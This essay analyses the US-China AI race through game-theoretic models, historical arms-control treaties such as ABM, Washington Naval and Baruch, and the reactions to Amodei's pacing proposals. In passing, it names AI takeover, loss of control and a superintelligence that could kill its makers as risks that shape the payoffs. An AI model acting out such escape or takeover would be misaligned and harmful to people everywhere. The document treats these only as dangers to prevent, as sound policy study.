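The payoffs in these tables partly reflect how each state sees the other's weapons. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, even when no state wants to attack. The others respond by arming, and the first state may end up no safer. An American lead in AI that Washington sees as protection can look to Beijing like preparation for domination, and Chinese efforts to close the gap can look to Washington like a bid for supremacy.

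Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain. It is also more likely when joint restraint is valuable, a joint race is harmful, and each side expects the other to cooperate. A government that cannot change its rival's character may still be able to change some of these conditions. For example, it could keep enough defensive capability that a rival's cheating would hurt without being fatal.

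Jervis's other two conditions concern the technology. The dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, because a state can then protect itself without threatening its neighbours and has less reason to fear a surprise attack. It also eases when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, because a peaceful state can then show that it is peaceful. Of the four possible combinations, the most dangerous is the one in which attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look the same.

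In some areas of AI, offensive and defensive capabilities may be hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so rivals can infer little about a state's intentions from the fact that it has one. It is less clear whether such models help attackers or defenders more, and the balance may change as the models improve.

### Repetition and delay

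States usually choose more than once and can watch and respond to each other, which may make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states play the first game over and over, and each will race for ever once it discovers that the other has cheated. A state that cheats gains an advantage until it is discovered, but then permanently loses the benefits of mutual restraint.

Let T be the payoff from exploiting the other side, R the payoff from joint restraint and P the payoff from a joint race. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one, so that δ = 0.9 means that a payoff next round counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. If cheating goes unseen for *n* rounds, the two options are worth:

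- **Keeping the agreement:** R in every round, which adds up to R / (1 − δ).
- **Cheating:** T for *n* rounds and P ever after, which adds up to (T(1 − δ<sup>n</sup>) + Pδ<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ<sup>n</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs in the first table, the right-hand side is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is about 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.31 after eleven, so the agreement can survive a delay of about ten rounds before anyone notices cheating. A less patient government, with δ at 0.8, would be deterred only if others discovered its cheating within four rounds.

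Now suppose that exploiting the other side is worth 12 instead of 4. The right-hand side rises to 9/11, or about 0.82. Restraint can still hold with a delay of one round, since 0.9 is greater than 0.82, but not with a delay of two, since 0.9 squared is 0.81. If T is above 21, restraint fails even when the other side discovers cheating after one round.

The exploitation objection is therefore much stronger if winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage. An agreement on ordinary weapons may survive even if cheating takes months to detect, because a few months of cheating gain little. If a few months of secret AI development could settle the contest, detection that slow would come too late, and the loser might have no later chance to retaliate.

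*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, includes this ending in its model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In each round of the game, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. The game stops when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Until then, both countries gain from ordinary progress in AI.

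If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain restraint, provided that countries gain more from ordinary progress when both develop steadily than when both accelerate. If AGI is likely to arrive very soon, those gains matter little, so each country mainly weighs the advantage of being first against the risk of disaster. This suggests that an agreement is easier to keep while AGI seems remote. But Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival constant throughout each game, so they do not show whether the same agreement would last as AGI came closer.

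### Models of the AI race

A decisive advantage is less worth racing for if the race could destroy both sides. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises that advocates of racing accept: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises, but argue that anyone who holds them should fear the race itself.

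If a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces, that country would have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the system was finished. A system that could defeat any army could also kill its own makers if they lost control of it. It could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of it would also gain as much power over their own country as over foreign ones.

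Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

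That inference depends heavily on valuing exploitation at 0. Katzke and Futerman say that a survival-minded state counts being at a rival's mercy among the worst possible outcomes. If being exploited is worth −10 instead and nothing else changes, the rival's restraint must be about 58 per cent likely for restraint to be the better choice. The low figure is reasonable only if a joint race would be almost as bad as defeat. They think it would be, but a government that expects to survive a race will not agree.

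Their own illustration shows how such a government might reason. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be as bad for Americans as losing control. A government that cares about national survival would then build it. If the chance of China going ahead were below 10 per cent, the same government would hold back.

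Abraham and colleagues do not assume either dilemma. In the one-round version of their model, both countries suffer a loss if either accelerates, because the resulting AGI is riskier. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Acceleration then brings an expected gain of 2.4 (30 per cent of the difference between 10 and 2). If the shared loss is below 2.4, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, joint restraint becomes stable, although each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

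#### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

These models treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) allows one state to be ahead, which brings its model closer to the situation Americans fear. Two of the seven people who wrote it, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

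In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses keeps developing AI, but more slowly and safely, so it can still win. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, it faces a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The results fall into four "worlds". Both states race in one and both pause in another. The third is the trust dilemma, and in the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

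The table applies their formulas to two cases in which the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The numbers measure how bad a disaster must be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

| Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | Leader with a 90% chance if both act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Either both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
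| Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

If disaster is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader in the right-hand column does better by pausing, even though it knows that the laggard will race. Its chance of winning falls from 90 to 67 per cent, but racing would add a serious risk of disaster to a contest that it will probably win anyway. The laggard accepts the risk because its own chance rises from 10 to 33 per cent. The leader is exploited in the sense defined above, since it would be better off if the laggard paused too, but it would be even worse off if it raced.

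Amodei hopes that a wider American lead would make limits easier to negotiate. In the table, whether it would depends on how much the laggard fears disaster. With a disaster cost of 2, evenly matched states could keep a joint pause, but a laggard facing a strong leader would race. With a disaster cost of 5, the lead helps, because both states then pause without needing to trust each other.

Joint restraint also becomes easier if the loser still gets part of the prize or if both states are less sure that superintelligence can be built. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing public warnings, international summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

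#### When a greater danger does not slow the race

The most pessimistic result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), by the finance scholar David Tan. The paper considers two players, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the AGI is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it is not, whoever deployed it.

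Suppose the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and a disaster would cost each player 100. The player who deploys first can expect 24 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment, which leaves −6. The player who waits gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, which leaves −20. Deploying first therefore brings an expected loss, but waiting brings a loss that is 14 larger.

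If the disaster were ten times as bad, the first player could expect −186 and the other −200, so deploying would still be better by 14. The risk of disaster is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

Greater danger can even encourage racing if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each player believes its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe but its rival's only 60 per cent. If a disaster is worth −100, waiting is now worth −40, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 14 to 34. A worse disaster would increase this advantage further, because each player thinks its rival is more likely to cause one.

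Tan disagrees with the more hopeful models mainly about what happens when a state holds back. Katzke and Futerman compare racing with a world in which neither side builds superintelligence, so restraint can remove the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, joint restraint makes AGI safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody always wins, but a state that pauses causes no disaster if it wins. In Tan's model, a player that waits doesn't change the odds of disaster, because its rival deploys instead.

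Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons makes this assumption clear. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival does not strike either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to wait. Tan's AGI race has no such peaceful alternative. He says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

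Tan's result therefore does not rule out a trust dilemma. It covers only the case in which the rival is racing, and in a trust dilemma the best response to a racing rival is to race too. Tan expects a leader to wait if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from ready. But he warns that near the end of the race, the same monitoring could show a laggard that it is about to lose, and the laggard might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

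Tan also proposes reducing the prize for coming first. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent would stop either player from deploying before their combined benefits outweighed the risks. But the loser would have to believe that a winner with overwhelming power would still share.

The disagreement is thus partly about how China would respond to American restraint and, from Beijing's side, how the United States would respond to Chinese restraint. Tan's model fits better if Chinese developers would continue at the same speed whatever Americans did, while the trust dilemma fits better if Beijing would slow down in return for a binding American limit. No American government had offered such a limit by late 2026, so the question remained open.

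### The philosophers' case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing would assign and revise them to reach the trust dilemma. Leonard Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors. The table shows the revisions in order.

| Step in the argument | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Joint race | Being exploited |
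|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of racing include hostile takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it and a war to stop a rival from getting it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that these rest on different assumptions, so a critic who rejects one must still answer the others. They add that speed reduces the time for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or use it to make the next one safe, before a stronger one replaces it.

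Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. An advanced AI might allow its owner to dominate a country that has only today's technology, but not one whose AI is only slightly weaker. Dominance might require a very large lead, which rivals could shrink by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Rapid self-improvement could produce such a lead, but they argue it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

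The third row still favours racing, because the two options are equal if the rival holds back and racing is better if the rival races. Only the last revision makes restraint the better choice when the rival holds back, so the argument works only if cooperation brings real gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to reduce the risks of AI and perhaps the risk of war. They could have reached the same result by lowering the payoff for racing alone to reflect the danger of losing control, as Abraham and colleagues do.

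They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They consider that case unrealistic, since a state's conduct affects what its rival does. Announcing a race gives other countries a reason to join, and predicting that a race is inevitable can help cause one. In 2025 they believed that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing fairly little and researchers still moved freely between countries. They concede that if countries cannot cooperate and AGI really would let one state dominate others, racing is one of the few ways left for a state to protect itself.

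Aschenbrenner and other supporters of racing can accept much of this argument and still refuse to hold back first. It explains why both sides might want joint restraint, but not how either could be confident that the other would hold back too.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

None of these models can establish which game the United States and China are playing, because each author chose the payoffs or the range of payoffs, and the results follow from that choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that readers should attach importance only to the order of their numbers. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. But a government can't use it to work out how much confidence it needs in its rival, or how long it can safely let cheating go unnoticed, because both depend on how far apart the payoffs are.

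Better data would help only a little, because nobody has observed a superintelligence, a decisive victory won with one, or the disaster that might follow. Surveys can measure what researchers expect, but a government's choice depends on what its leaders believe and value. Roussel and colleagues note that elections may also lead politicians to put short-term advantage above their country's long-term interest.

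Most of the models also assume that both sides see the same dangers. Suppose instead that American leaders have the payoffs of the trust dilemma in the second table, while Chinese leaders consider the danger remote and have those of the prisoner's dilemma in the first. China then races whatever the United States does. American leaders can work this out, so they race too, although they would have preferred joint restraint. The same happens with the roles reversed, so in a single round, a race starts if even one government considers the danger remote.

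According to Chan, Chinese policymakers seem to think self-improving AI is far off, which suggests that this difference is real. Trump's dismissal of the dangers suggests that Washington may not be worried either. A government that fears disaster therefore has good reason to persuade its rival of the danger, but the warning will come from a competitor that would gain if the rival alone slowed down.

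## Whether a proposal is a tactic to slow a rival

Warnings about the dangers of AI often come from the listener's competitors. A frightened company or government would call for restraint, but so would one that only wanted to slow its rivals. Amodei's September essay drew this suspicion. Chinese state media called it a plan to hold China back, Trump said that efforts to slow AI could let China move ahead, and some American critics thought Anthropic would benefit most.

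### How Beijing read the essay

In the mildest response, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". However, Amodei does not speak for the US government, and Trump rejected his plan.

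The Global Times argued that the essay was really meant to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial also warned that excluding China from AI innovation would itself raise the risk of losing control of the technology.

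China Daily, another state newspaper, described the essay and the endorsements that followed from other American AI executives as a coordinated response to Chinese competition. It alleged that the executives aimed to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily's comparison of the companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The commentary also said that China and the United States should cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone.

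A few days later, the Global Times extended the charge to Amodei's American opponents. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought the executives calling for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that a company that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would slow down itself. Qi added that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models was only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

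A shrinking lead gives American companies a motive to seek a slowdown, but it does not show that they acted on that motive. The broader claim is almost impossible to test, because both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down would count as containment. Ma's prediction is more useful because the companies' actions can prove it wrong.

These newspapers show how Beijing wanted people to see the essay, which may differ from what Chinese officials privately believed. The hostility began before the essay appeared. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 31 August that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and set out conditions for talks.

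### What in the essay supports that reading

Chinese commentators link pacing to the American lead, and Amodei made the same link himself. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Besides chip controls, he wanted Washington to act against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial concern for Anthropic rather than a threat to national security.

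How much of a proposal is about restricting a rival, compared with cooperating with it, also matters. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the public policy writer Aditya Sinha counts three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing. Sinha adds that every measure for slowing China would also slow other countries trying to catch up, including India.

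Anthropic had taken a similar position in an earlier paper, which described two scenarios for 2028 and preferred the one in which democracies had a "commanding lead", gained partly by tightening controls on the computing power available to Chinese laboratories. Amodei's November sequel again combined coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the sequel also endorsed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress.

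Amodei's position is internally consistent. He thinks that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, partly because Chinese projects could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. If he is right, chip controls give American companies time to be careful. But this reasoning offers China very little. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the American broadcaster NPR that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like when the other side is restricting China's access to compute. Such cooperation has to cover dangers that do not depend on who is ahead, such as accidents and biological weapons, if China is to gain from it.

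### Whether one proposal can be both a gift and a trap

Trump and the Global Times make incompatible claims about the policy's overall effect on the American lead, so they can both be right only if they mean different versions of it.

Suppose that the United States is six months ahead and that both countries would normally make 12 months' worth of progress in the next year. American companies slow down and make only eight months' worth. The lead at the end of the year then depends on China:

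| What happens in China | Chinese progress | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers continue at full speed | 12 months' worth | 2 months |
| Developers slow by the same amount | 8 months' worth | 6 months |
| Chip controls slow them by twice as much | 4 months' worth | 10 months |

Trump had something like the first row in mind, while the Global Times had the third. They disagreed about whether China would slow down voluntarily and whether chip controls work. China Daily weakened its own side's argument on the second point by saying that American attempts to block Chinese AI had apparently failed, citing the success of the DeepSeek and Kimi models. If the controls fail, an American slowdown helps China, whatever its proponents intended.

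A proposal can also help a rival in one period and hurt it in another. Chinese developers might catch up during an American slowdown because they can copy or improve existing methods, then fall behind again when the next generation of models requires chips they cannot buy. Two governments that care about different periods could therefore both expect to gain from the same deal, or both expect to lose.

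### Suspicion of China's proposals

China has presented itself as the champion of cooperation on AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026) and proposed a "just and equitable" system for governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting*, 2026). A year earlier, a Chinese vice foreign minister told a United Nations meeting that AI governance should respect sovereign equality and every country's right to develop AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025).

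An American sceptic can read these proposals much as the Global Times read Amodei's. Supporting a right to develop AI requires no concession from China and makes American chip controls look illegitimate. It also appeals to poorer countries that China hopes to win as users of its AI. WYSO reports that Xi has promoted a governance framework among the Global South while describing China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

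In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng openly recommends this kind of competition, urging China to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. The essay's title, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", borrows Mao's phrase for building strength at the edges before taking the centre. But Di is an academic, and the essay does not show what Xi's proposals are for. Americans who treated it as Chinese policy would make the same mistake as the Chinese officials who treated Amodei's essay as American policy.

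Beijing has a selfish reason to want American companies to slow down. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could find software vulnerabilities at scale and endanger China's critical infrastructure. A limit on those models would make China safer and help Chinese developers catch up, and a Chinese official could sincerely want it for both reasons.

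### The charge of regulatory capture

At home, Amodei's critics accused him of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they benefit it instead. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Sinha explains how it might work in AI. If a model with a certain capability needs a certificate, companies that already have such models and can afford the tests keep their positions, while newcomers struggle to pass. Amodei also wanted an exemption from competition law so that companies could agree to limit the rate of progress. Such an exemption would give competitors an obvious opportunity to protect one another.

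In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, for instance by making its existing testing practices compulsory for its competitors. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. Karpf also doubts that evaluators based inside a company would stay independent, because many will hope for a job there if they earn much less than its engineers. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

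Some evidence weighs against the charge. Sinha notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. In his November essay, Amodei also opposed letting a federal law override stricter state laws in most areas, and said obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The charge is therefore stronger against the certificates and the company-approved evaluators than against the whole programme.

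### Three purposes in one treaty

Self-interest has always been common in arms control. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer traces arms control's three purposes to different beliefs about what causes war.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What a treaty should do | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Groups that promote war, such as the arms industry | Cut weapons and weaken those groups | Until further cuts replace it |
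| Stability | Weapons that reward attacking first | Limit those weapons and protect deterrence | Permanently |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep peaceful states stronger than aggressive ones | As long as it remains useful |

Using limits to gain an advantage over a rival can be justified as a way to keep the peace. If some states start wars when they think they can win, limits that keep them weaker may prevent those wars. This justification is hard to apply because each side may regard itself as the peaceful one.

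Amodei's argument contains all three lines of thought. His warning that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom resembles the reasoning behind disarmament. His warning that self-improving AI may outrun human control resembles the reasoning behind stability, and his claim that authoritarian states must not get ahead resembles the reasoning behind advantage. Chinese state media concentrated on the pursuit of advantage, and they do not seem to have imagined it. Maurer's history suggests that Amodei could seek advantage and still be sincere about the other two concerns.

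#### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Maurer traces the idea of the 1972 ABM Treaty to President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences and feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited only American defences. Richard Nixon then came to office promising to restore American superiority. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would produce a much better defensive system than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with 12 sites.

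Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban missile defences. They feared these would upset the balance between the superpowers, since a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over funding the first phase of the Safeguard missile defence system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

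That vote changed what the Pentagon wanted from a treaty. Laird and Packard still thought missile defence favoured the United States, but no longer expected Congress to pay for 12 sites. A strict limit would at least stop the Soviet Union from building defences that the United States, for political reasons, could not match. They could therefore support nearly the same limit as their opponents in the government, who thought the weapons were dangerous in anyone's hands. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed allowing each side one or two bases, and the Soviet negotiators immediately accepted the principle.

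The Pentagon soon regretted the offer. When senators seemed willing to fund more sites, Laird and Packard began demanding four American bases for every Soviet one. American negotiators retreated to two for one, while the Soviet side insisted on equal numbers. The Pentagon then asked permission to deploy thousands of short-range interceptors while the Soviet Union kept a single site near Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. The final treaty allowed each country two bases, later reduced to one.

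Kissinger wanted both stability and an edge. In a memo of May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "‘equality’ at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Equal numbers left room for that edge:

- **Testing.** The treaty permitted some testing and a small deployment, although a complete ban would have been easier to check.
- **Research.** It allowed research into more advanced defences, as long as neither country tested or deployed them.
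- **Withdrawal.** A country could leave if its "supreme interests" required it. Soviet negotiators thought this clause unnecessary, but Pentagon and White House officials insisted on it.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave those who wanted stability immediate limits on missile defences, while giving those who wanted an American advantage time to improve the technology. In December 2001, after Russia had refused to change the treaty, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it to develop missile defences. Someone who suspected in 1972 that the Pentagon saw the treaty as temporary would have been right. Yet the Soviet Union and then Russia had also faced only minimal American missile defences for almost 30 years.

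#### Battleships and Pacific bases

Sometimes an agreement gives each side a different advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's, but the United States also agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Its larger fleet would therefore have had to fight there far from secure harbours and repair yards. Maurer concludes that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in north-east Asia, the region it cared about most.

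This suggests that an AI deal between unequal powers need not set equal limits. Salib and Goldstein argue that China is unlikely to accept permanent second place, but it might accept a lower limit on one thing in return for something it values more. Such a bargain can fail, however, when one side stops valuing what it received. In the naval case, many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

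#### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 American plan for nuclear weapons shows how the order of steps can make a proposal look like a trap. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from mining uranium to running reactors. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

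This looked to the Soviet government like a plan to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Without a veto, it would depend on a United Nations in which most members sided with the United States. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, then work out the controls. That would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

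Both plans would have led to a world without national nuclear arsenals, but each left the steps that were risky for the country proposing it until last. The Soviet objection would have been a serious one even if every American official had been sincere. Better terms might not have produced an agreement, since Joseph Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A proposal to limit AI raises the same difficulty if the country that is behind must accept the limit first and receive chips, technology or a share of the benefits later.

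### When motives matter

One reply to the charge of trickery is that it attacks the proposer instead of the proposal. An agreement can benefit both sides without either being generous. A limit on AI that protects everyone from a dangerous system does so even if whoever proposed it also hopes to sell more software. The Soviet Union, for example, accepted equal limits on missile defence from officials who had tried to get unequal ones.

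This reply works best when the terms are clear and the other side can judge their effects for itself, as with a limit of two missile bases. A promise to slow "unchecked" progress is much more open to interpretation, because somebody must decide which progress counts, which tests are adequate and when the limit ends. If American companies and evaluators make those decisions, Beijing has good reason to care what they want. Motives can also matter long after an agreement is signed, as the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause shows, because they help predict who will leave and when.

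In AI, motives also matter because much of the evidence that frontier models are dangerous comes from the companies that build them. A Chinese official who cannot examine those models has to decide how far to believe a competitor, partly by judging its motives.

A useful test is whether the United States would accept the proposed limits if China were six months ahead and controlled the supply of chips. If it would not, the terms probably favour the leader, even if the person who wrote them was honest.

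### How a proposer can show sincerity

A state's assurances do little to show that its proposal is sincere, because a state trying to slow a rival could give the same assurances. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can build trust through costly signals. A signal works if it requires a sacrifice larger than what an insincere state would gain by winning its rival's trust, but smaller than what a sincere state would gain.

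The payoffs in the earlier tables show why a signal of sincerity is not credible just because it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose that a sincere state has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and an insincere one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Either type gets 1 if it and its rival both race. If the rival trusts it and holds back, a sincere state also holds back and gets 3, a gain of 2, while an insincere state races and gets 4, a gain of 3. Each type will make a sacrifice to win that trust only if the sacrifice is smaller than the gain, so an insincere state has reason to make any sacrifice that a sincere one would.

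| Sacrifice | Cost to the sincere state | Cost to the insincere state | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small gesture | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |
| A large payment | 2.5 | 2.5 | Only the insincere state |
| Giving up a means of attack | 1 | 3.5 | Only the sincere state |

In this example, a sacrifice can prove sincerity only if it hurts an insincere state more than a sincere one, because the insincere state has more to gain from deception. Giving up a weapon that is useful mainly for attack meets this condition, since a state that never planned to attack loses little.

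Real signals are rarely so decisive, but they can still change a rival's mind. Suppose the rival thinks a state is 30 per cent likely to be sincere and will hold back only if that chance is at least 50 per cent. Suppose also that every sincere state would make a certain sacrifice, but only one in five insincere states would. Of 100 such states, 30 sincere and 14 insincere ones would make it, so a state that does is about 68 per cent likely to be sincere, and the rival holds back. If nine in ten insincere states would make the same sacrifice, the chance rises only to about 32 per cent, and the rival does not hold back.

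By this reasoning, a refusal to end chip controls is weak evidence of bad faith. If China did intend to race ahead, selling it large numbers of advanced chips could be disastrous for the United States, so even a sincere American government might keep the controls. Trying to widen the American lead is harder to excuse, because it worsens China's position even if the current lead is enough to protect the United States.

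The condition for talks that Bloomberg reported, proof that safety rules bind American AI companies, comes closer to a good signal. A government that feared AI would want such rules anyway, while one that cared only about beating China would resist any that were strict enough to slow its own companies down.

### Small steps and large concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start when neither side trusts the other enough for a large concession. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choosing. The first side continues for a while even without a response, taking only steps that leave it able to defend itself. The steps grow if the other side reciprocates. If the other side takes advantage, the first side resists firmly and then returns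 to conciliation.

Kydd's theory implies a weakness in this plan, since an insincere state may give up little by imitating a step that is small enough to be safe. Repetition helps, because a long series of steps requires more sacrifice than one, but a patient deceiver could cooperate until the stakes were high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Mikhail Gorbachev's policies included weak and strong signals. In 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and so lost little by pausing. His later concessions were harder to dismiss. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions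 from Eastern Europe. The following year, he let the region's communist governments fall without sending in the army.

Kydd treats these later concessions as costly signals, because a Soviet leadership that still hoped to dominate Europe would have needed the forces and allies that Gorbachev gave up. A sceptic can answer that Gorbachev had little choice, since the Soviet economy was failing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that some observers see his concessions as the acts of a politically weak leader who needed an agreement for domestic reasons. But his motives matter less for the withdrawal of tanks than for verbal assurances, because a Soviet army with fewer tanks in Eastern Europe was less able to launch a surprise attack, whatever his reasons for removing them.

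### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. If a leading AI company did this, Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would really slow down looks wrong.

The effect on AI progress was probably much smaller than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Anthropic continued its other research and development, and says the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

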